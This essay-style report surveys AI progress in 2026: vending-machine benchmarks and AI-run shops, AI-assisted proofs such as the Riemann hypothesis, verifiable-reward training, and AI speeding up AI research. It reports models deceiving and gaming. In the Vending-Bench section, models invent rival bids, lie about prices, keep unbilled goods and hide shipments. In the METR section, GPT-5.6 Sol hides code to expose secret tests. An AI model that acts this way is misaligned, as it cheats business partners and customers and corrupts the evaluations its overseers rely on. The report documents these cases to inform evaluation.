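Andon Labs also runs a simulation so that it can test every new model on the same business. According to Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, each model gets $500, a vending machine and one simulated year. It has to find suppliers, negotiate by email, keep the machine stocked and pay a fee of $2 a day. Andon added problems it had met with its real machines, including suppliers who overcharge, switch the goods or go out of business, and unhappy customers who demand refunds. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, so it tests long-horizon reliability rather than single-shot reasoning, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*.

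| Model | When reported | Average final balance |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | $5,478 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | $8,018 |
| Claude Opus 5 | August 2026 | $11,182 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | $15,515 |
| GPT-6 Sol | September 2026 | $14,428 |
| Grok 4.7 | September 2026 | $10,537 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | $9,235 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | November 2026 | $16,484 |
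| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | $9,628 |

The best balance tripled in a year. Sherwood News' *Gemini 3 is insanely good at visual reasoning* attributes the first of these results to relentless negotiation and describes OpenAI's model of the time as too trusting. Andon finds that the most successful models also use their tools at a steady rate all year, without the decline that used to occur during long runs. Small differences in the averages mean little because each comes from only five or six runs, and Andon gives Opus 5's average a margin of about $2,100 either way. The table includes no result for a competent person running the same machine, so it doesn't show whether $16,484 is good by human standards.

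General ability is a poor guide to the ranking. Claude Fable 5.2 had the best score on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness, but it came twelfth here, behind the much older Opus 4.7. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 recognised the test and remembered reading the paper about it. The model treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap and suspected the people it dealt with weren't real. It also placed orders too small for wholesale prices, bargained weakly, paid 40 per cent more than necessary for the same goods and had trouble keeping track of earlier events. Andon attributes only part of the low score to the model's caution. Fable 5.2 might therefore do better in a real shop, but probably not by enough to close the whole gap.

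Models' treatment of other people has changed more than their profits have. Claudius was a pushover, but several of its successors cheat. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus 5 invented bids from rival suppliers during its record-setting run. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes a similar trick by Opus 5.5, which was paying $1.35 per soda. It asked its supplier for a price of $1.00 and was refused. It then told a competing supplier that it was already paying $1.00, and that supplier matched the price. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't been charged for. Grok 4.7 wrote a policy of hiding duplicate shipments and refused most refunds.

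Andon counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose, so these lies were not memory errors. The instructions may have encouraged the lies, because they tell the model that only its bank balance counts. But dishonesty evidently isn't necessary for profit on this test, since GPT-6 Astra never lied and earned more than any of the models that did.

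The models had certainly learned to handle money, but they still handled people badly. They had gone from giving in too easily to taking advantage. An employer who saw only the balances would wrongly conclude that they had learned to handle people too.

### Shops with real customers

By August 2025, Andon Labs had installed seven real vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies, according to its *Safety Report August 2025*. In April 2026 it opened a shop in San Francisco under an AI manager called Luna, with a starting budget of $100,000. The shop has human employees and a three-year lease, according to Latent Space, which interviewed Andon's founders. The interview also covers Andon's café in Sweden, rotten tomatoes, and the hidden difficulty of selling goods that spoil.

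The café has done badly. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that the café makes fewer than 10 sales on most days, and that on many days Mona, its AI manager, costs at least as much to run as the café takes in. In the simulation, a year of GPT-6 Astra costs $810 in fees, about a twentieth of its final balance. If each café customer spent $10, the café would take in less than $100 on most days, which wouldn't pay for one full-time employee. A person might have failed in the same premises, and there is no comparable café with a human manager to check against. But working out what the neighbourhood will buy is part of a manager's job, and the simulation supplies customers by formula.

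Andon Labs has since asked models to think of a business as well as run it. Its *Make Me a Million-Bench* lists 15 real online businesses, including a printer of funeral programmes and a translation service. They had made 12 sales in total, and all 15 were losing money, with a combined loss of $2,742. New businesses often lose money at first, and 12 sales are too few to tell how these will do in the long run. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, mentions that Mollick gave Fable 5.2 a similar task in November.

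### Unwritten context, exploitation and long relationships

These shops illustrate three of the causes of unevenness that Toner describes. One is that much of what a worker needs to know is not written down. Claudius charged $3.00 for Coke Zero next to a staff fridge that held the same drink for free. Anyone standing in the kitchen would have noticed the problem, but Claudius had only messages and records. Missing context was only part of the problem, though, because Claudius did not change course even after a customer explained the situation. In cases where nothing else was wrong, the solution was to supply the missing information in writing, as Anthropic did when it added purchase prices to the inventory.

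Customers who try to exploit the system are harder to deal with. If each attempt to get something for free has a 1 per cent chance of success, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts will work, and whoever finds the successful argument can repeat it or tell a colleague. Unlike a model looking for a proof, a model running a shop has to succeed every time. Improving its average judgement therefore helps less than a firm limit, such as software that rejects any price below cost.

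Relationships add a difficulty that appears only over months. A good shopkeeper knows which regular customer always pays, which one always wants a refund, and when a small favour will bring someone back. Cash lacked this judgment and approved nearly nine in ten requests for leniency. A customer database can record who asked for what, but someone still has to interpret the record. The simulation covers relationships poorly, because lying to a supplier may have no consequences after the deal, while real wholesalers in one city talk to one another and remember who cheated them.

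### Learning on the job

A human shopkeeper who made Claudius's mistakes would probably make fewer of them by the second month. Claudius did not, because it lacked continual learning. Training sets a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds, and ordinary use doesn't change them. An agent can therefore remember an event only while the event is still in the text the model is processing, or by saving a note and rereading it later.

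Updating the weights after each day's work would be closer to how people learn, but it is difficult because new training tends to overwrite older skills, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Researchers can reduce the damage by mixing old material into the new or by training only a small set of added weights. An employer would still have to check that the updated model was safe. Customers could also try to teach it bad habits. In the newsroom, for example, a shopkeeper that learned from every conversation might have learned to give journalists free PlayStations.

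In late 2026, agents can often do without such updates on tasks that last about a day. *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, 2026) describes four agents given a single goal, to defeat the dragon at the end of the video game. The agents shared a memory, divided the work and passed on what they learned. They succeeded after 27 hours, 2,783 programs and 605 deaths, and the researchers never had to intervene. Their persistence was impressive, but it was all within a single run of one game.

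Andon Labs' *Blueprint-Bench 2* comes closer to testing learning between jobs. Agents draw floor plans of 50 flats from photographs, one after another, and keep a notepad so that lessons from one flat can help with the next. Gemini 4 Carbon matches the human score of 0.586 out of 1. This score doesn't show how much the notes helped, since a model could reach it if it was good at floor plans from the start. Comparing the last ten flats with the first ten, or wiping the notepad halfway through, would measure the learning.

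Notes also help only if the agent diagnoses its mistake correctly. In AI Village, a public project that gives models from several companies their own computers and a shared chat, Google's Gemini attributed its own misplaced clicks to software bugs. An agent that records "the website is broken" will be no better at clicking tomorrow, and a system that updated its weights could make the same error permanent. Claudius, by contrast, agreed with the correct lesson but didn't apply it.

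The evidence is thinner for work that lasts months. The best models now stay coherent through a simulated year, but that doesn't show that they improve with experience, and each run starts again with $500 and no experience. Forrester's finding that Astra's learning ends with the session suggests that this gap remained in September. A firm can fill part of the gap by doing much of the learning itself, keeping good records and revising its procedures after each failure for the model to read.

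### A lasting weakness or a series of repairs?

The office shop supports the view that simple fixes removed most of the failures. Within a year, newer models, a visible purchase price and a rule about checking quotes had turned a loss into a profit. The tungsten cubes were therefore a poor guide to how well the following year's models would manage money. Anthropic had predicted this improvement after the first phase, when it wrote that AI middle managers were plausibly on the horizon despite the losses. The improvement also fits Aschenbrenner's argument that capable models fail because they lack obvious tools.

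Models have improved less clearly at dealing with people. Claudius remained easy to manipulate after two changes of model, and the newsroom emptied a shop that had better tools and a supervisor. Toner's account predicts this, because tools can provide missing information more easily than judgement about whom to trust. But the models in the newsroom trial were a year old by late 2026, and later ones bargain much harder with dishonest suppliers. Later models have also begun to lie, which is further evidence that models won't always be too accommodating. How tough a model is seems to depend heavily on its training and instructions, which developers can change, although they have not yet made a model that is consistently both firm and fair.

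The café and the online businesses are the best current evidence for a lasting weakness, because they involve late-2026 conditions and real demand. They are also the hardest to interpret, because there were no human managers for comparison and the online businesses had very little time to find customers. For now, an employer could reasonably let a model handle stock, orders and routine prices, while software enforces a minimum margin and a person decides on refunds, unusual contracts and anything a customer is pressing hard for. A second newsroom trial, using late-2026 models, would be a better test of whether that person is still necessary than another simulated year.

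## Mathematics in 2026: who gave the direction?

Mathematics is probably the field where AI moved fastest from assistant to leader. A computer can now check whether a mathematical proof is correct. On 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced that a language model had, for the first time, resolved a fairly well-known conjecture. Williams (2026) points out in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that a proof of the most famous open problem in the subject came exactly six months later.

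Producing a mathematical result involves choosing the problem, suggesting an approach, checking the argument and explaining it, as well as finding the proof. How much of this other work people still did in 2026 is evidence about whether a system that outperforms experts still needs them to direct it.

### Alpöge, Claude and the Riemann hypothesis

In 1859 Bernhard Riemann studied a function whose zeros govern how regularly prime numbers occur. He hypothesized that all the zeros, apart from a family that mathematicians understand well, lie on a single line. If they do, a standard formula for counting primes is extremely accurate. For the roughly 38 billion primes below a trillion, its error would be at most about 1.1 million.

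Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on 20 November that he and Claude had found a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. The best evidence of who did what is his own statement, which *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length. *Re* (Borretti, 2026) quotes another passage, in which Alpöge recalls secretly planning as a student to attempt the problem decades later, and trying to learn every tool it might need.

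The proof derives from an argument that the mathematician Sergei Stepanov used on a simpler analogue of the hypothesis. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 roots, if a root repeated 50 times counts as 50. So if someone can build such a polynomial in which every point of interest is a root repeated 50 times, there are at most 20 of those points. The usual way to detect a repeated root is to differentiate, and nobody knows how to differentiate a whole number, so whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to a repeated root.

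Alpöge says he steered the work towards combining two ideas that appeared together in a toy version of the problem, then found the right analogue in the real problem. For the real problem, he and Claude considered chaining "theta lifts", operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another, with each lift standing in for a repetition of the root. Claude suggested a chain as long as the square root of the range of numbers, or a thousand lifts for primes up to a million. Alpöge expected that suggestion to astonish other mathematicians, and says there were tens like it. He writes that "Claude far outpaced me" near the finish.

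On this account, a person chose the problem and supplied the opening ideas, and the AI did most of what followed. Alpöge works for the company that sells Claude, so he has a reason to praise it, but he also gives it credit that he could have kept. His 41-day timeline starts on 6 October with an OpenAI result on "Stepanov determinants", so some of the direction may have come from another company's AI.

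Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, concludes that current AI could not have done this alone. In August, Claude had something close to a trial without a guide. Anthropic reports that it failed to resolve the hypothesis when asked, but proved a new result about the zeta function as a by-product. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* described the hypothesis as no closer to a solution. The failure fits Marcus's view, but by November there were also new ideas to build on and perhaps a stronger model. In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, Persiflage (2026), a number theorist who blogs under that name, attributes Alpöge's success to some mixture of skill and access to better models, and admits to not knowing how to judge his achievement.

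Marcus also argues that AGI has not arrived, because an AGI would not have needed a guide. This doesn't follow if AGI means matching most human experts. No human expert had managed the proof in 167 years, so a system could need help with it and still be better than nearly everyone in the field.

### Checking 17 million lines

Alpöge released no readable paper. Written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. He instead published 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The next day's certificate, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), covers four questions that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had set out for any such proof:

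- Does the formal statement mean what mathematicians mean? It was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, and experts had vetted it.
- Does the code compile? Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same output.
- Does it prove that statement, and not a lookalike? Two independent programs confirmed that the statements match.
- Does it exploit a bug in Lean? Several checkers, some of them by outside developers in other programming languages, accepted the proof.

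Only the first question requires much mathematical judgement. People had to be sure what the theorem claimed, but they no longer had to follow the proof to know it was correct.

Understanding the argument is taking longer. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a 265-page draft guide, written with the help of AI tools from three companies. It reduces the hypothesis to one main inequality, and that inequality to thirteen further statements, none of which it proves outright. Marcus called a proof of 250,000 pages "hardly elegant", but three days later a version appeared that was 76,000 lines of Lean, less than half a per cent of the original. Rubinstein's checks confirmed the shorter version too. Alpöge had predicted that the proof would shrink almost at once.

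### Three results with less visible guidance

The year's other landmark results seem to have involved less steering, although the people behind them have described it in less detail.

| Result | Who posed the problem | How the proof came about | Checking and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit distance, May | Paul Erdős, 1946 | An internal OpenAI model found it | Nine outside mathematicians verified it |
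| Unique Games, October | Subhash Khot, 2002 | OpenAI's AI found it, in a release where most results took one prompt | Lean certificate, and a paper that is very hard to read |
| Aaronson-Ambainis, November | Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis, 2009 | A startup ran its own harness on an internal Claude model | Lean certificate, and an exposition by four researchers |
| Riemann, November | Bernhard Riemann, 1859 | Alpöge guided Claude | Lean certificate, and an unfinished guide |

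Erdős's problem is to find the maximum number of pairs that can be exactly one unit apart among a given number of points in a plane. Four points can form at most five such pairs, and Erdős made a conjecture about how fast the maximum grows as points are added. OpenAI's model disproved it, and The Decoder reported that nine outside mathematicians verified the argument. They checked it in the traditional way, by reading the proof and agreeing that it worked.

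The Unique Games Conjecture concerns problems that are hard to solve even approximately. One is to split a network in two so that as many links as possible run between the two parts. A standard method always achieves at least 87.8 per cent of the best possible number, and the conjecture implies that guaranteeing even slightly more is as hard as solving such problems exactly. OpenAI released its proof on 6 October as one of several hundred results. Torres relays a Quanta report that most of them came from a single prompt, whereas Alpöge gave repeated guidance. If the Unique Games proof was typical, people contributed very little beyond the question before the checking began.

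The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture is about polynomials, but its motivation came from quantum computing. If a quantum algorithm looks up *T* bits of its input, a polynomial of degree at most 2*T* gives its probability of answering yes. The conjecture is that if such a polynomial varies appreciably, at least one bit has a substantial influence on it. A classical computer can therefore look up that bit and repeat the process until the answer hardly varies. This rules out a large quantum advantage in the number of look-ups for yes-or-no questions on most inputs.

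The startup Physical Superintelligence proved that for a polynomial of degree *d*, some bit has an influence of at least about 1/*d*⁶, or one in a million for degree 10. The Quantum Insider reported that the startup's system found the proof on the third day of a run. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, says he doesn't know how much the startup's harness contributed compared with the model. People had already worked out why the statement mattered before the AI proved it.

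The most heavily guided of these results was also the latest, and it answered the hardest question, so guidance did not simply fade as the year went on. A better explanation is that AI needed direction on problems at the limit of its ability, and that this limit moved. Three days after the Riemann announcement, Anthropic and OpenAI released separate proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the famous P ≠ NP problem. Aaronson (2026) explains in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that the two companies proved different lower bounds. The release of both proofs on the same day suggests that no single guide was indispensable, although mathematicians may have helped at both companies.

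### How checkable answers train a model

A verifiable reward is a training signal that a computer can check. Laboratories differ in the details, but the basic method works like this:

1. Developers collect problems whose solutions a program can check, such as a sum with a known answer, a coding task with tests or a theorem stated in Lean.
2. The model makes several different attempts at each problem. Suppose it makes 16.
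3. The program gives each attempt a 1 if it passes and a 0 if it fails. Suppose 4 pass, for an average of 0.25.
4. Training compares each attempt with the average, so a pass scores +0.75 and a failure −0.25. It then adjusts the model's weights to make the kind of reasoning in the passes more likely and the kind in the failures less likely.
5. Developers repeat this over a great many problems and move on to harder ones as the model improves. If all 16 attempts pass or all 16 fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from that problem.

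Lean accepts any valid proof, so nobody needs to know a theorem's proof in advance. The model can therefore learn methods that no person has thought of, which may be how OpenAI's AI proved the Unique Games Conjecture with a construction that experts found alien.

Accurate checking matters most when success is rare. Suppose only 10 of 1,000 attempts at a hard problem are right. A perfect checker rewards only those 10. A judge who also passes one in 20 of the wrong attempts rewards about 50 more, so five-sixths of the rewards reinforce wrong answers. Human experts and AI judges make mistakes at least this often on many questions of strategy or taste, and a model can learn to produce whatever they tend to approve.

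Strategy also has the slow feedback that Lee described, and a firm can't make the same decision 16 times to compare the outcomes. Even if it could, luck would make them hard to compare. The dividing line is therefore how easily and accurately a result can be checked, and it also separates tasks within other kinds of work. A program can check whether an invoice matches an order, but not whether the supplier was a good choice.

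### Unevenness as a budget

Shu and Wei (2026), in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation*, treat jaggedness as the result of spending a limited training budget unevenly. Training changes a model in small steps, and they measure how much each step affects each ability. An ability's share of the total effect is its share of "optimization energy":

*Eᵢ* = |effect of the step on ability *i*| / sum of the absolute effects on all abilities

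If a step improves proof-writing by 9 units and planning by 1, their shares are 0.9 and 0.1. The shares add up to 1, so a larger share for one ability leaves less for the others. Shu and Wei then suppose that the training objective gives full weight to short tasks and a small weight, *ε*, to long-term behaviour. An ability that matters only for long-term behaviour then improves at a rate proportional to *ε*. With a weight of 0.01, it improves a hundred times more slowly than at full weight.

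Their main theorem, that uneven effort must produce uneven gains, does not hold as they state it. Suppose that, at the current stage of training for each ability, a unit of effort adds two points to proof-writing but only one to planning. If proof-writing gets one unit and planning gets two, both gain two points, and their assumptions allow this. The conclusion does hold when one ability gets nearly all the effort and another almost none.

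The model is most useful for its predictions, which nobody appears to have tested. It predicts that an AI system will remain uneven if developers make it larger but keep training it on the same narrow objective, which supports the forecast that the first AGI will have gaps. It also predicts that adding an explicit objective for a neglected ability will revive that ability. This supports the forecast of an all-round AGI, provided that developers can find a reliable signal for abilities such as judgement.

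The model also allows for "coupling", in which training one ability improves another. If learning to prove theorems also teaches an AI to plan and to notice its own mistakes, training in mathematics could improve its weakest abilities in other areas. If coupling is weak, Williams may be right that AI could solve the hardest mathematics problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. GPT-6 Astra's low score on office processes suggests that coupling between mathematics and office work has been modest so far.

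### Choosing problems and explaining proofs

None of the four results shows whether AI can choose a good problem, because people had chosen all four problems long before. The August by-product is slightly better evidence, since nobody had asked for that theorem. Claude offered to write it up as a paper and recommended that a human number theorist check it. Claude had recognised a worthwhile result in a failed attempt, which is a small part of mathematical taste.

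Researchers find taste hard to measure, too. In *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity*, Mathur, Boscoboinik and colleagues (2026) gave 19 base models 155 open-ended questions, such as how to detect a new force of nature. They counted how many ideas each model produced before it repeated itself or stopped making sense. Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged about 18 ideas without extended reasoning and more than 30 with it. The stronger models were also more erratic, producing many ideas on some questions and very few on others. These models are old, and the count doesn't measure whether any idea deserved years of work.

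Human taste is also an imperfect standard. On 24 November, OpenAI announced a proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4, which means that doubling the number of rows and columns in two large square tables of numbers makes multiplying them take about 4.8 times as much work. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls colleagues who were extremely confident that the exponent was 2, which would mean 4 times as much work.

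The clearest weakness is exposition. In *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked for years towards a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, describes OpenAI's paper as so badly written that nobody could read it without AI help. Its citations were often irrelevant, and it used earlier work without explaining how it avoided known obstacles. Moshkovitz had to ask Astra to assemble one basic claim from pieces scattered across the paper. A reward for valid proofs would produce this sort of writing, because a proof checker doesn't test whether a person can follow the argument.

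Terence Tao, a leading mathematician at UCLA, thinks unreadable solutions could do lasting harm. The Navier-Stokes problem asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down, and its answer would barely change weather forecasting. The problem is valuable largely because of the ideas people develop while trying to solve it. Tao (2026) warned on 3 September that a mostly AI-generated solution could spoil the problem as a source of further advances. If he is right, "solve this problem" was an incomplete instruction, and a system could follow it perfectly and still defeat much of its purpose.

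People have repaired some of this damage. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University used AI to solve a related fluid problem and spent weeks reworking the arguments into acceptable form (Tao, 2026). In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), Tao ranked three new results by how "digested" they were. A readable proof about frictionless fluids came first and the Riemann proof came last, although Tao observed that mathematicians could at least ask its human author about it.

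De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, go further and define a proof as something that gives people insight, so a certificate alone doesn't qualify. A reader of Persiflage's post objects that mathematicians accept the classification of finite simple groups even though nobody understands the whole proof. Persiflage, whose post ends "Now the work on RH can begin," argues more persuasively that proofs used to come with an author who understood them, and now they can come without one.

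Exposition may be one of the easier gaps to close. Developers could reward a model when readers, or weaker models, can answer questions about a proof after reading the model's explanation. Rewarding a good choice of problem would be much harder, because its value may take decades to appear.

### A stage that ended, or a special case?

Supporters of the all-round forecast can point out that in about six months mathematicians went from using AI as an assistant to struggling to keep up with it. *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) compares the proof to Move 37, the move with which Google DeepMind's AlphaGo surprised experts at the board game Go in 2016. *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) quotes an earlier statement by Buckmaster, who called the Navier-Stokes result a "Deep Blue–Kasparov moment", after the computer and the world chess champion it beat. On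 this view, mathematics has largely stopped needing human direction, and other fields will too.

Supporters of the uneven forecast can accept all of this and reply that mathematics is the field best suited to verifiable rewards. The safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects the methods to generalise to anything "you can definitely test". He worries that this includes AI research, but even his forecast doesn't cover work that nobody can test.

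The second reading explains more of the evidence, including the contrast between Astra's mathematics and its office work. But it gives little reason to be confident about how long any particular human role will last. Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. As late as July, forecasters on Metaculus expected a solution in the 2040s, and just before the announcement they expected one in about 2035. Claude itself put the chance of a proof within a 40-day window at 0.05 per cent and called any estimate above 0.5 per cent badly miscalibrated. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) says he had told a dinner guest the night before not to count on several more years, but even he had not known that the proof was about to appear.

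People spent their time carefully checking the statement of the theorem and then, after software had checked the steps, working to understand the result. Firms in other fields could do the same with code or engineering calculations if they can write an equally exact test of success. Moshkovitz imagines a future that is "heavenly" for mathematicians with creative ideas that AI could help check and implement.

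Not everyone shares that hope. De Toffoli and Duede say many in the mathematics community are deeply unhappy with the year's results. They call it reasonable to worry that mathematics may no longer need human mathematicians if AI can solve problems like these.

Such worries could affect who gives direction in future. Alpöge could guide Claude because he had spent years learning the tools of number theory. If worried students leave the field before they gain that kind of knowledge, fewer people may be able to direct AI on the problems where it still needs help, or to explain what it has found.

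## AI that does AI research

Aschenbrenner expected automated researchers to close AI's remaining gaps within a year or so. The mathematical results of 2026 made this easier to believe, because much of AI research also consists of finding something that works and letting a computer check it. By November, several forecasters were making a version of his argument in which AI only has to surpass people in one field first:

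1. AI becomes excellent at writing code and running experiments, since a computer can check most of the results.
2. Coding and experiments take up so much of AI research that the research speeds up.
3. AI also learns to judge which experiments are worth running, so it no longer waits for people to decide.
4. Progress keeps accelerating even if computing power and real-world data grow no faster than before.
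5. The resulting improvements in how AI learns are general, so they remove its weaknesses in other fields.

In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel agrees that AI is still worse than people at almost everything. He says GPT-6 can solve famous mathematical problems but can't edit his videos. Still, GPT-6 does nearly everything far better than GPT-3 did. Patel expects AI that excels at research to produce that much progress in a single year, so its narrow skill at research would soon lead to broad skills.

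### Tasks that take a person a week

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has the best-known evidence on the first step. It times experts on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to AI. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines a model's 50 per cent time horizon as how long people typically need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. A ten-hour horizon therefore describes how hard the tasks are, and the model may need much less time to do them.

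At the start of 2026, the longest horizon METR had measured was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. In January, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the record would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, considered that prediction much too conservative because Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours.

METR published its latest measurements on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. It also reports that the length of task models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months, which is a tenfold increase each year. If that trend continued, models would finish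 ten-week tasks by November 2027.

These numbers have wide margins of error. METR's range for Opus 4.6 was 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few very long tasks and often had to guess how long they would take a person. It has since added much longer tasks, which may partly explain why its figure for Astra is so far above the 12 hours Huxiu gave in September.

Cheating makes the measurement even harder. METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same software. On one task, Sol hid code in its submissions to reveal the secret tests, and on another it extracted source code that revealed the expected answer. Sol's horizon depended heavily on how METR treated these attempts.

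A model's time horizon also depends on the kind of work. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that horizons are about 20 times longer on software tasks that are cheap and easy to check than on METR's tasks, but only a half to a third as long on a random selection of work inside AI companies. If those ratios still hold, a model with a 40-hour horizon on METR's tasks would have a horizon of about 800 hours on the easily checked tasks and 13 to 20 hours on typical AI company work. The first step of the argument is therefore largely true already, but the tasks with the longest horizons are not typical of research.

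### From faster coding to faster research

In a trial that METR published in 2025, experienced software developers took 19 per cent longer when they could use AI, although they believed it had made them faster. By February, METR (2026) had newer data that put developers at 1.04 to 1.2 times their normal speed with AI. METR thought this estimate was too low, because developers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. The 2025 slowdown is therefore out of date, but the trial is still a good reason to distrust people's estimates of their own speed.

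Reports from inside the laboratories suggest much larger effects. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) reports Anthropic's claim that Claude led more than 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. OpenAI says that the heaviest-using tenth of its researchers went from using about $1,000 of coding agents a day at the start of the summer to more than $7,000 by the end of August. Spending measures how much people use a tool, not how much they gain from it. The share of work that AI leads is more informative than either spending or the share of code that AI writes, since a model can write all the code for an experiment that a person thought of.

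Faster coding speeds up research only as far as the rest of the work allows. If AI makes a share *c* of the work *s* times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, then

speed-up = 1 / (1 − *c* + *c*/*s*)

If coding is half the work and becomes ten times faster, research becomes about 1.8 times faster. Thomas Kwa of METR has examined the extreme case, in which no amount of code can substitute for other kinds of work. In that case, if researchers spent half their time on other work, even instant coding could at most double their output. Researchers can partly escape this limit by changing how they work, for instance by trying ten ideas that are quick to test instead of thinking hard about one.

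METR spent 11 weeks between August and October studying Anthropic, reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI.

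METR's estimate of the acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how it analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Outsiders also can't check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from competitors.

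If progress has doubled, researchers must be working far more than twice as fast. Cotra (2026) explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Suppose 60 per cent of the growth in effective compute normally comes from better algorithms and 40 per cent from more computing power. If computing power keeps contributing 40, doubling the total means raising the contribution of algorithms from 60 to 160, about 2.7 times its usual level. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 for this multiple.

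Finding algorithms takes labour, but it also takes computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter about equally:

rate of discovery ∝ √(labour × computing power for experiments)

With the same computing power, discovery 2 to 3 times faster then requires 4 to 9 times as much labour. Working faster also uses up the easy improvements sooner, which raises the estimate to about 10. By the earlier formula, a tenfold speed-up is possible only if AI helps with at least 90 per cent of the work. Claude leads 26 per cent of the work, which can't account for the speed-up, because removing that share would make the whole job only 1.35 times faster. So either people are also working much faster on the parts they still lead, or the doubling is an overestimate.

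Anthropic's staff informally say that internal models make them about 12 times as productive, which Cotra finds surprisingly close to the estimate of 10. Staff surveys deserve some caution, though. Anthropic has asked employees whether a model could replace a junior researcher, and it used survey results in its February risk report to argue that Opus 4.6 was not close to automating research. METR (2026) objected that the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse and the framing was poor, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no. METR still agreed with the conclusion about Opus 4.6 because of other evidence.

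METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is less reassuring about the next generation, judging it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold for automated research. The direction of the second step is therefore well supported, but estimates of its size depend on one company, one disputed index and evidence that few people have seen.

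### Judging what to try

Patel thinks AI research needs less original insight than people assume. His example is the transformer, the 2017 design behind modern language models. Many researchers had already recognised the value of its main component, and Patel's friend Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, argues that someone could have invented the transformer two years earlier. Such research relies on connecting known ideas and testing them persistently, which AI did very well in mathematics.

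AI research may suit this approach even better than mathematics does. Toby Ord, whom Patel quotes, observes that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics. That is a serious shortcoming in mathematics, where the aim is understanding. It matters less in AI research, because a laboratory mainly wants a better model and will accept an algorithm that nobody can explain.

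Cindy Wu, replying to Patel on X, objected that the hard part is deciding what to measure. To train a model in good judgement, for example, researchers must turn a vague idea into a score that the model can't raise by cheating. Patel answered that good measures already exist, such as how accurately a model predicts text it has never seen, how quickly it masters a new video game, and how many open mathematical problems it solves.

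Those are reasonable measures of general ability, and a program can calculate them. But Sol's attempts to read the hidden tests show that an AI doing research might game its score. A method that leaks the test text into the training data would raise the text-prediction score without improving the model. Laboratories can guard against this by testing each promising result on data the agent has never had access to, but they would have to do so for a great many results.

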